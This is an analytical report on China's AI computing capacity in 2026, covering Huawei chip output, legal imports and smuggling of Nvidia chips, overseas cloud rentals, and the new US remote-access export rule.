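McGuire's deliberately aggressive assumption of 800,000 chips in 2025 is now Epoch AI's central estimate. Patel and colleagues expected output to fall in 2026 unless Huawei obtained more foreign HBM. They dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei designed the 950PR around it, and that chip now makes up half of the estimated total. Some older forecasts counted dies instead of chips. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* put 2026 output at up to 1.6 million dies, enough for only 800,000 chips with two dies each.

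Chinese memory production could surprise forecasters next. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis figures that show CXMT's HBM production rising from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. It assumes CXMT reaches the 30,000 rate only in December, and applies its five-month production lag. Without these two assumptions, Huawei could make about 960,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM instead of 240,000. Its total would rise to 1.24 million H100e, and Nvidia's lead would fall to about 18 to 1. That much output is unlikely in 2026, because Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the fourth quarter, but a faster increase at CXMT would have a large effect in 2027.

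Analysts also disagree about the quality of Chinese memory. In *Escape Velocity*, the consultancy Futurum places CXMT one generation behind the leaders and expects it to ship the equivalent of HBM3E, the type in Nvidia's H200, in 2026. Epoch AI puts Chinese HBM two generations behind.

Processor supply could grow quickly too. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, after spending almost nothing in 2022, and that the combined output of its own factories might exceed SMIC's in 2026. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes a scenario in which SMIC doubles its wafer capacity and Huawei uses advanced packaging to make up for older manufacturing. While HBM is scarce, extra wafers wouldn't do much for 950DT production but would be more useful for the 950PR, which doesn't need HBM.

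Huawei has also accelerated its designs. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the training version of the next chip, the Ascend 960, will arrive three quarters earlier than planned. According to Somala and Bye, Huawei now targets a sevenfold performance gain over two generations, partly from better use of short number formats. But Huawei admitted at the same event that it can't make enough chips to meet demand, and has said that mainland China will lag in manufacturing processes for a relatively long time.

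These arguments make a higher Chinese total plausible, but they don't bring it close to Nvidia's. Doubling Huawei's 2026 output would still leave Nvidia ahead 13 to 1, and Nvidia's output is growing as well. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times Huawei's Chinese-made supply to 11 times by 2028, but over the same period its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7 times to 9. Multiplying the two shows the gap in computing power falling from about 200 to 1 to about 100 to 1.

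In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, China would start 18 times as many high-bandwidth memory (HBM) wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100 chips a year, still less than Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's output in 2026.

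## Count the foreign chips inside China

At the end of 2025, the foreign chips inside China had about 1.1 million H100e of computing power, somewhat more than the 900,000 H100e that Chinese companies had supplied. Chinese buyers had acquired about 460,000 H100e legally, and smugglers had probably brought in around 660,000 more. Vendors' sales data make the legal figure fairly reliable, but the smuggled total could be less than half or more than double the central estimate. The US decision to allow H200 sales added little in 2026, because only about 40,000 of the chips had entered mainland China by November.

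### Legal purchases by model

ChinaTalk counts the chips that Nvidia and AMD sold to China under the rules in force at the time. Google and Amazon mostly use their chips in their own clouds, and Intel's Gaudi had no confirmed Chinese buyers.

| Chip | Main legal sales ended | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| AMD MI250X | October 2022 | 3,000 | 600 |
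| Nvidia A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | April 2025 | 32,500 | 21,500 |
| **Total** | | **about 2 million** | **about 463,000** |

The H20 makes up three-quarters of the chips but just under half of the computing power, because of its low arithmetic speed. The H800 makes up only 6 percent of the chips but provides a quarter of the computing power.

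Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for China, so an estimate of each chip's total sales is also an estimate of China's purchases. But the A100 sold worldwide, so an analyst has to guess what share went to China. Uncertainty about that share is the main reason ChinaTalk's 90 percent range runs from 395,000 to 570,000 H100 equivalents.

The total leaves out orders that were still pending, including Alibaba's for the MI308X. It also doesn't account for wear. The A100s are at least four years old, so some of their 62,000 H100e may already be out of service.

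### Buying ahead of the controls

Export controls stop new shipments but don't remove chips already in China. A Chinese company that expects a ban therefore has good reason to stockpile chips. Nvidia's redesigns gave buyers several chances to do this. When the October 2022 rule stopped A100 sales, Nvidia offered the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips but about the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100. Sales of these chips stayed legal for a year, and Nvidia later offered the H20.

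China bought about 155,000 H100e of A800s and H800s in that year, five times the annual rate of the two years before. Stockpiling can't explain all of the increase, because the H800 was much faster than the A100 and demand for AI chips had grown everywhere. The clearest rush was for Samsung's high-bandwidth memory. By Patel and colleagues' count, more than 60 percent of all the stacks Samsung sent to China went in the four weeks before the American controls took full effect.

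Buyers rush to purchase chips before a deadline, so one quarter's imports don't reliably predict the next quarter's. H20 sales stopped in April 2025, and Beijing restricted imports of the chip after Washington allowed sales again in July. China's stock of legally imported chips then stayed near 460,000 H100e until the first H200s arrived in 2026.

### What happened to the H200

Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report, puts the limit under the American licenses at 100,000 chips per company. If all ten approved companies had the same limit, they could have bought a million H200s, equivalent to a million H100e. That is more than twice what China had legally bought in all previous years.

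Few of the chips arrived. In April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China, according to the newsletter AI Central. On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). American licensing was not the obstacle by then, since Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, describes a growing group of licensed buyers who were receiving almost nothing.

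Beijing held up imports by approving them case by case, and by August ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 chips each. To protect domestic chipmakers, Chinese regulators wanted companies to keep the rest of their allowance outside the mainland, and said they could send the chips to Hong Kong. But Hong Kong doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The 600,000 H200s reportedly stored there would need 765 megawatts before cooling, at 10.2 kilowatts per eight-chip server.

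| Stage | H200s |
|---|---|
| Licensed by Washington | up to 1 million |
| Reported in storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | 600,000 |
| Implied by Nvidia's reported sales, August–October 2026 | about 86,000 |
| Delivered to mainland China | about 40,000 |

The last figure is an estimate from *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) by Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling. It fits AsiaOne's report that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each. The 86,000 figure is Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales divided by a price of $28,000 per chip.

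The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At the same price, that many chips would cost $16.8 billion, seven times what Nvidia reported for the quarter. Earlier deliveries can't explain the difference, because Kessler's July testimony covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips as sales, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

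Only the 40,000 chips belong in a count of China's installed stock. The chips in Hong Kong are better treated as a reserve that Beijing could release. If there really are 600,000 of them, their combined computing power is about two-thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

Nvidia doesn't expect to add to the foreign chips in China soon. In November it stopped shipping AI chips there and left Chinese data-center revenue out of its quarterly forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, returned as chief executive on November 23. But *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that political pressure was growing in both countries, so his return may not restart shipments.

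These numbers are far below Grunewald's earlier forecast that legal imports would supply about 60 percent of the computing power China would add in 2026. Chinese designers will probably add 1.1 million H100e this year. If they were the only other source, legal imports would have had to reach 1.65 million H100e to make up 60 percent of the total. The 40,000 H200s delivered so far make up less than 4 percent, and even a million would have made up only 48 percent. Forecasting legal imports now requires predicting the decisions of both the US and Chinese governments, and in 2026 China's decisions mattered more.

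### Allegations of smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much computing power smugglers physically moved into China through 2025. One of its two models starts with diversion, meaning chips that leave the legitimate supply chain, and the other starts with resale on China's gray market.

The diversion model uses a database of a dozen cases from indictments and press investigations, excluding attempts known to have failed. The smallest case involves a college student and six chips.

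| Case | Chips | H100e | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 | Criminal charges |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | Criminal investigation; the company denies smuggling |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 | Chief executive has pleaded not guilty |
| Nine others | 19,000 | 18,000 | Varies; one case ended in a plea deal |
| **Total, as Epoch AI gives it** | **about 157,000** | **about 282,000** | |

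The rows don't add up exactly because the figures for the larger cases are rounded. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90 percent of the computing power, and no court has established either allegation. The plea deal covers 1,776 chips. The total of 282,000 H100e could be too high, because some of the alleged smuggling may not have happened, or too low, because some real smuggling has surely gone unnoticed.

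### From allegations to an estimate

Epoch AI corrects for both problems. In simplified form, the calculation is:

smuggled computing power = alleged amount × share that is true and reached China ÷ share of smuggling that investigators detected

Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and that between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips did. The middle of each range gives 106,000 H100e for Supermicro and 55,000 for Megaspeed, and the other cases bring the total to 189,000. Subtracting 20 percent for inaccurate reporting leaves 151,000. If investigators detected a quarter of all smuggling, the total would be four times as large, or about 606,000 H100e. Epoch AI's simulation, which draws from the whole range of each input, gives a median of 530,000.

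The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions. Its columns give the results if none, half or all of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China.

| Detection rate | None | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.07 million | 1.51 million | 1.96 million |
| 25% | 428,000 | 606,000 | 783,000 |
| 60% | 178,000 | 252,000 | 326,000 |
| 80% | 134,000 | 189,000 | 245,000 |

The detection rate matters far more than any single case, but it has the least evidence of any input. The median of about 25 percent draws on studies of other offenses, which put detection rates at 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. Epoch AI argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illicit trade because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. Its range is still wide, from 10 to 80 percent, though a technical note to the same study gives the upper end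 as 60 percent.

A single rate also works poorly when two cases dominate the evidence, because one more discovery of that size could change the result a great deal. For example, ChinaTalk's modeled estimate of smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro charges became public, although the charges concerned shipments that had already taken place.

### Later findings on Megaspeed and Supermicro

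Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and found about 86,000, and Epoch AI's figure of 50,000 missing chips is the difference. Nvidia has since said that visits to more warehouses accounted for "substantially" all of them, but it hasn't published a number. Grunewald also reports that two of the eight data-center operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers.

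The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). If investigators find all the missing chips outside China, the rough estimate above falls from 606,000 to 428,000 H100e. Any of those chips that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia would then be counted only as rented computing power, to avoid counting them twice.

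Epoch AI's database does not include a larger allegation. Two people who know a Megaspeed executive said that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. If this were true and none of those chips were already in the database, the total number of alleged chips would rise to nearly 400,000, compared with Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000 for all smuggling, detected or not. Epoch AI's estimate of the detection rate, the total, or both would then be too low. But the claim is second-hand, and the chips may overlap with Megaspeed's known purchases.

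American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. They specifically allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. That would be about 29,000 of the 141,000 H100e listed for this case in the database, if the mix of chips was the same throughout. Other passages in the indictment imply that more than half of the servers went to China.

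Later reporting supports the view that the servers left Thailand. Grunewald identifies the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok firm. Its purchases would have needed over 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. The servers were therefore probably not all running in Thailand, though this doesn't show where they went.

### The gray market inside China

The resale model multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal in China, so vendors advertise, and journalists can find them. In 2024 *Wall Street Journal* reporters counted more than 70 distributors but spoke to only 25, and *New York Times* reporters counted nearly 100 but spoke to only 11.

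For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 gray-market vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips each, or about 118,000 chips in all. Because some buyers arrange their own imports, Epoch AI assumes that vendors handle 82 percent of the trade, and dividing by 0.82 gives a total of 144,000 chips. The full simulation gives a higher total because a few very large vendors can raise it by more than many small ones lower it.

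The *Financial Times* reported that a single vendor, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips during the three months in 2025 when Washington blocked the H20. The newspaper put the whole market in that period at over $1 billion, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100e. Epoch AI's own estimate for 2025 averages 120,000 H100e a quarter, nearly three times the amount the newspaper documented.

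For 2024 and 2025 together, the two models give similar answers.

| Model | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI combines the diversion and resale models by averaging their random draws, giving more weight to diversion. The combined median is still closer to the resale figure because both models occasionally produce very high values. For example, with equal weights, draws of 500,000 from one model and 2 million from the other average 1.25 million, far above either model's median.

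Averaging also narrows the range, since a high draw from one model is often averaged with a lower draw from the other. This is reasonable only if the two models' errors are independent, and they are partly shared because the evidence overlaps. Five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, and the servers in the *Financial Times* investigation may include some from the Supermicro case. If one model is simply wrong, the other's wider range applies. The range of 290,000 to 1.6 million is therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

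### Other estimates of smuggling

CNAS published an estimate by Grunewald and Tim Fist for 2024, and ChinaTalk added one for 2025. The table shows the central estimates from Epoch AI's comparison.

| | CNAS (2024) | ChinaTalk (2025) | Both years, CNAS and ChinaTalk | Both years, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 136,000 | 216,000 | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| H100e | 103,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 | 663,000 |

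Epoch AI's total is 23 percent higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 47 percent higher in H100e, so much of the disagreement is about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newest models, the B200 and B300, each of which counts as more than two H100s. ChinaTalk assumes a larger share of H100s. For 2024, ChinaTalk counts CNAS's roughly 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e, but they come to only 103,000 H100e if a third of them were older A100s.

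The three estimates share sources and methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took the structure of its resale model from CNAS. All three also rely on many of the same press investigations. Grunewald was himself unsure, and The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* cites his estimate that smuggled chips made up anywhere from a tenth to a half of China's capacity for training AI models in 2024.

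A smuggled chip may also be worth less to its owner than a legal one. Nvidia won't service it, and according to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how well other engineers can repair large clusters. None of the estimates discounts smuggled chips for this.

### Customs records as a check

Trade data provide evidence about smuggling that doesn't depend on indictments or journalists. In work for Epoch AI, Juniewicz found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade. Smuggling could produce such a gap, because an exporter has to hide the shipment from the authorities enforcing the controls, while the importer in China has less reason to hide it.

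The cases in Epoch AI's database imply prices of roughly $15,000 to $25,000 per H100e. At those prices, $3.2 billion would buy between 130,000 and 210,000 H100e, or 20 to 32 percent of the central smuggling estimate, which is a plausible share for one route among several. But the trade category covers servers in general, and two countries' records can differ for innocent reasons, for example when goods pass through a third port. The gap makes it more believable that hundreds of thousands of H100e were smuggled, but it does not establish whether the total is 300,000 or a million.

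Individual shipments are much harder to trace. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Asian trade data for restricted Nvidia chips. It identified 50 shipments diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million, or less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap. Counting only documented shipments would miss nearly all of the trade that the other evidence points to.

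The central estimate of 660,000 H100e also covers only the period through the end of 2025. Smuggling may have slowed since then, because investigators have disrupted several large operations, but recent charges, if well founded, show that it hasn't stopped. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that prosecutors have charged a Chinese national over 917 servers, which would hold about 7,300 chips at eight per server. If smugglers had kept up their 2025 pace through November 2026, they would have added 440,000 H100e, for a total of 1.1 million.

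## Count the computing power China rents abroad

Chinese companies were renting roughly 1 million H100e of foreign-owned computing power in early 2026, nearly as much as all the foreign chips inside China provided. By the end of the year they may be renting about 1.5 million. Cloud companies don't disclose these rentals, so analysts estimate the total from press reports, tenders and forecasts. An American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 could reduce the rentals from February 2027, though Chinese companies would still have some legal ways to rent.

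### Kinds of rental

Some Chinese companies rent computing power from American cloud providers, including on chips inside the United States. TweakTown's *Loophole*, citing The Information, describes ByteDance renting Oracle's Nvidia chips there and China Telecom making similar arrangements with other providers. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, thinks Chinese companies probably still rent chips in the United States but finds much better evidence that they rent in third countries. Tan suggests they prefer third countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home.

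Other Chinese companies rent from neoclouds in Southeast Asia and Japan. Until November 2026, a non-Chinese neocloud could buy Nvidia's newest chips for use in many of these countries and rent them to a Chinese company. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, points out that American licenses limit how many H200s each Chinese customer can buy, but no such limit applied to renting the faster Blackwell chips. The chips Chinese companies rent abroad therefore tend to be newer than the ones inside China.

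Chinese companies also lease data center space abroad, paying a landlord for the building, power and cooling. Even there, they need an American license to install restricted chips of their own, so the servers may hold older or weaker chips, or chips that belong to someone else. If a neocloud installs its own chips in space that ByteDance leases, one dataset may list the site as a Chinese data center while another lists the chips as a cloud rental. Adding the two datasets would count the chips twice.

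### Deals with known chip counts

Only a few deals come with a number of chips. The table converts them at 2.27 H100e per Blackwell chip.

| Renter | Supplier | Place | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Oracle | Johor, Malaysia | perhaps 250,000 B300e when complete | 570,000 |
| ByteDance | Aolani | Southeast Asia | reportedly about 36,000 B200s | 82,000 |
| Tencent | Datasection | Osaka, Japan | 15,000 B200s | 34,000 |
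| INF Tech | An Indonesian data center | Indonesia | about 2,300 Blackwell chips | 5,000 |

Tencent's deal is among the better documented. Tan reports that the company agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to the chips, and SoftwareSeni's *The AI Overwatch Act and Remote Access Security Act* identifies the provider as Datasection. The price comes to $80,000 per chip, which would pay for about 21 months at the median rental price for B300s. Tan also reports that many Chinese customers have reserved capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. Tencent's contract is probably much shorter than that, unless it got a very large discount.

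The figure of 36,000 chips for ByteDance and Aolani is less certain than Tencent's 15,000. ByteDance's cluster with Oracle affects the total far more. SemiAnalysis has described ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer, and their largest joint cluster, probably the one in Johor, could reach about 250,000 B300e. It can't have been that large at the end of 2025, because Oracle then owned about 900,000 H100e worldwide, including about 250,000 H100e at the site it was building for OpenAI in Abilene. A finished Johor cluster would have left almost nothing for Oracle's other customers.

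The four deals add up to about 690,000 H100e. The Johor cluster, counted at its planned size, makes up more than 80 percent of that total. If only half of the cluster were running, the total would fall to about 400,000.

Megaspeed could add about 190,000 H100e, if the roughly 86,000 chips that Nvidia found in its audit were the same mix as the missing ones. Some of those chips may serve other customers or overlap with a deal in the table. The number is unlikely to have grown much since, because Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to a government statement that ABC News carried.

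An analyst should count a neocloud's chips only once someone has confirmed that they are still abroad. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At 1,472 watts per H100e, that is about 1 million H100e, well above Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling through 2025. Some of those chips may still be listed in a neocloud's inventory as capacity for rent.

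### The estimates and how analysts made them

ChinaTalk built its estimate from individual projects. Its simulation gives each one a range of possible sizes, which is narrow for INF Tech, whose chips are confirmed, and wide for the ByteDance–Oracle cluster, the largest source of uncertainty. It adds ranges for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia and for American, European and other Asian data centers, using tender documents and press reports. It then scales up the total to allow for undiscovered rentals. The median estimate is 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

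The multiplier is the weakest input because no one knows how much computing power is missing from the known rentals. If those came to 690,000 H100e, a multiplier of 1.5 would give 1.03 million and a multiplier of 2 would give 1.4 million. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would say. It also considers rentals from neoclouds the least understood part of the total.

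For a second ChinaTalk estimate, Nick Corvino estimated that Chinese companies would need about 2.8 million H100e in all to train and run their models. Subtracting ChinaTalk's figures for the chips inside China leaves about 980,000 for rentals, very close to the simulation's median. With Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling, the remainder falls to 770,000. Corvino calls estimating from demand less precise than counting chips and accepts that both ChinaTalk totals could be wrong by similar amounts, so his result is only a modest check on the simulation.

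King gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100e, based on rentals that journalists have reported, and thinks the true figure is probably close to that if the reports are accurate. Such a tally is likely too low, because renters and cloud companies have little reason to publicize their deals. It can also be too high if reporters give a cluster's planned size instead of the part already running.

SemiAnalysis instead measures the overseas data center capacity that China's largest cloud companies lease. Everlyn and colleagues expect this capacity to double from 2026 to 2029 and approach 4 gigawatts, which implies about 2 gigawatts in 2026. If all 2 gigawatts powered AI chips, they could run 1.4 to 2.5 million H100e, but much of the capacity presumably runs shopping sites, video and ordinary cloud services. The figure also leaves out the hundreds of thousands of GPUs that these companies rent from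 Western clouds.

Later forecasts point to rapid growth. A *South China Morning Post* report, relayed by ServerNews in October 2026, put China's remote access at 1 million H100e in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Pilz and Khan project 670,000 B300e for the end of 2026, which is about 1.5 million H100e, or 1.7 million at the higher conversion factor for Nvidia's rack systems. King's lower bound is also 670,000, but in H100e, so confusing the two units would understate Pilz and Khan's projection by more than half.

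| Source | Period | What the figure covers | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| King, lower bound | Published May 2026 | Reported rentals | 670,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Early 2026 | Known projects plus an allowance for unknown ones | 1.03 million (600,000–1.8 million) |
| ServerNews | 2026 | Remote access | 1 million |
| Pilz and Khan | End of 2026 | Projected rentals | 1.5 million |
| ServerNews | End of 2027 | Forecast made before the November rule | 2.8 million |
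| King, upper bound | Published May 2026 | Everything available to rent | 9 million |

The estimates from ChinaTalk and from Pilz and Khan are reasonably consistent. An increase from 1.03 million in the spring to 1.5 million in December would be slower than the past growth of the world's stock. Until a cloud company or a government publishes customer data, ChinaTalk's range is the best guide to early 2026, and Pilz and Khan's projection is a sensible central estimate for the end of the year.

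### Why 9 million is a limit on supply

King's upper bound starts with the 20 million H100e sold from 2022 through 2025. Removing chips sold to China and to companies that don't run clouds, such as Meta, leaves about 16 million. King then subtracts the computing power that clouds have set aside for American frontier labs, including data centers that opened as late as May 2026, which leaves about 11 million. King lowers this to 9 million after looking more closely at the smaller owners in Epoch AI's "Other" category.

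This calculation doesn't measure Chinese demand. The 9 million includes chips that banks, universities, drug companies and startups around the world are renting, and China could use all 9 million only if all those customers stopped renting.

Renting 9 million H100e would cost about $220 billion a year at the median price of $22.58 an hour for eight H200s. Everlyn and colleagues put the combined capital spending of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu at $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or $80 billion at an annual rate. ByteDance spends more than any of the three, but Chinese companies still couldn't plausibly rent anything close to 9 million. At the same price, King's lower bound would cost about $17 billion a year and ChinaTalk's median about $25 billion, large amounts that the biggest Chinese companies could still pay.

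The upper bound shows that supply wasn't the main constraint on Chinese rentals. Chinese companies could have doubled or tripled the computing power they rented without using up the supply, as long as they could pay and the owners were willing to rent to them.

### Training at a distance

Latency, the delay as signals travel between places, is a weak reason to discount the computing power Chinese companies rent in a single large data center abroad. ChinaTalk warns that latency probably prevents these companies from using rented computing power for large-scale training, which would make a million rented H100e much less useful to a Chinese laboratory than a million in Shanghai.

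During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results inside the data center, so a chip in Johor doesn't have to wait for one in China. The developer uploads the training data, sends instructions and downloads the finished model. Suppose the data consists of 15 trillion tokens at four bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could deliver it in about 13 hours, a small delay for a training run that lasts weeks or months.

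Distance matters more when a developer tries to combine chips at several sites. A laboratory that rents 20,000 chips in Malaysia, 15,000 in Japan and 5,000 in Indonesia can't easily use them as one cluster of 40,000. Total rented computing power therefore overstates what China could use to train a single model abroad. It better reflects how much work Chinese companies can do across many separate jobs.

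Chinese companies train AI models abroad. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, uses chips in Indonesia to train systems for finance and science. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency began mapping such rentals after the release of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, drew attention to them.

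Tan considers INF Tech's 2,300 chips enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That may be right for the most expensive models, but others need far fewer chips. INF Tech's cluster has about 5,000 H100 equivalents, more than three times what SK Telecom used to train a model with 519 billion parameters.

China's own laws may be a bigger obstacle than distance, as one reader of ChinaTalk's article argued, because they restrict sending Chinese users' data overseas. Companies in China need government approval to export personal data on a large scale. The rules should have little effect on early training, which uses mostly public text and code, but they make it harder to refine a model abroad using conversations with Chinese customers. They also make it harder to run a chatbot for those customers on foreign chips, because each question might contain personal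 data. ByteDance has fewer such problems when it uses chips in Malaysia to serve TikTok users outside China.

A count of rented H100e doesn't need a general discount for distance. But analysts should exclude scattered sites when estimating the largest possible training run, and be cautious about counting foreign chips toward services for users in China.

### The rule of November 2026

For years, BIS held that renting out computing power was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. The new rule limits such rentals by controlling the chips used to provide them.

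According to Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies if the data center's customers have an ultimate parent in one of those places. The Chinese company renting the computing power doesn't apply for the license.

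"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, the export-control measure of computing power. That equals about 758 H100s or 222 B300s, and the B300s would fill about three of Nvidia's large racks. INF Tech's chips in Indonesia total about seven times the threshold, and Tencent's in Osaka total 45 times.

The rule blocks some ways around the threshold. It counts "linked" data centers together, meaning networked sites that share work as a unified whole. It also applies when a data center changes the use of chips it already has, so a cloud provider that imported 5,000 chips for Malaysian customers can't avoid the rule by moving them to ByteDance a year later.

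Data centers that were already providing this much computing power have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule takes effect, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which mainly threatens their supply of new chips rather than directly ordering them to shut off the service. Morrison Foerster's lawyers call some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier deployments contestable, so companies may dispute how the rule applies to chips installed before November.

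A separate part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. American-headquartered companies are exempt if their suppliers report the transactions. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The table shows how the two requirements apply to new chips, assuming each Chinese customer would exceed the threshold.

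| Destination of the chips | License because of the country? | License because of Chinese use? |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud in Malaysia, serving ByteDance | No, with reports | Yes |
| Singaporean neocloud in Malaysia, with no Chinese customers | Yes | No |
| Japanese neocloud in Osaka, serving Tencent | No | Yes |
| American cloud in Virginia, serving ByteDance | No | Probably not |

### What could happen to the count

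The effect depends mostly on how many licenses BIS grants. If it refuses them and cloud providers end their existing contracts, China could lose most of its 1.5 million rented H100e within months. In *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, Michael Parekh (2026) expects the restrictions to free up chips and data center space for American laboratories, at least in the short term.

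Cloud companies might instead keep their Chinese customers and forgo new chips. The number of rented chips would then stay about the same while the rest of the world kept adding more. In December 2026, 1.5 million H100e is about 3 percent of the world total. If that total grew 2.5-fold in a year, the share would fall to just over 1 percent. In either case, the October forecast of 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027 now looks too high, unless BIS grants licenses freely or cloud companies evade the rule on a large scale.

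Small rentals would continue, but they couldn't replace the large ones, because a Chinese company would need about 1,300 unlinked data centers to rent a million H100e in blocks of 758. Large developers are more likely to hide who they are. Tan notes that a company can conceal its ownership through shell companies, mask its location with private networks, and spread a training job over several clusters.

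Stan reports another exception, for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. It could matter a great deal to ByteDance, which uses such systems to choose TikTok videos. Chips that rank videos still count as computing power in Chinese use, so the total could remain high even if the rule ended most training abroad. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether a chip rented under the exception was ranking videos or training a language model.

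Data centers inside the United States are probably the largest gap. Tan says that a sale to a company operating in the United States isn't an export, even when the buyer has a foreign parent, so BIS has few ways to control who rents the chips afterward. Chinese companies that lose access to Malaysian data centers could try to rent in Texas, although some may be deterred because American agencies could see more of their work there.

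The rule could also make the count more accurate. ABC News reports that overseas data centers serving Chinese companies will have to identify their end users. Together with the reports on American companies' imports, this information could give BIS the first systematic data on who rents what computing power. Analysts outside the government will benefit only if BIS publishes totals.

### The Remote Access Security Act

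Congress could close the gap inside the United States with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled chips wherever the data center is. According to Tan, if BIS issued rules under the act, cloud providers would have to verify their customers and could face civil or criminal penalties for violations. An earlier version passed the House but stalled in the Senate. The House has also passed the current bill, which Nanos and colleagues still listed as upcoming legislation on December 4, 2026.

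Supporters think it makes little sense to ban the sale of a chip but allow its rental. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argues that China's dependence on foreign cloud computing is a weakness Washington has not fully exploited. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* argues specifically for customer checks and notes that both the Trump and Biden administrations have proposed them.

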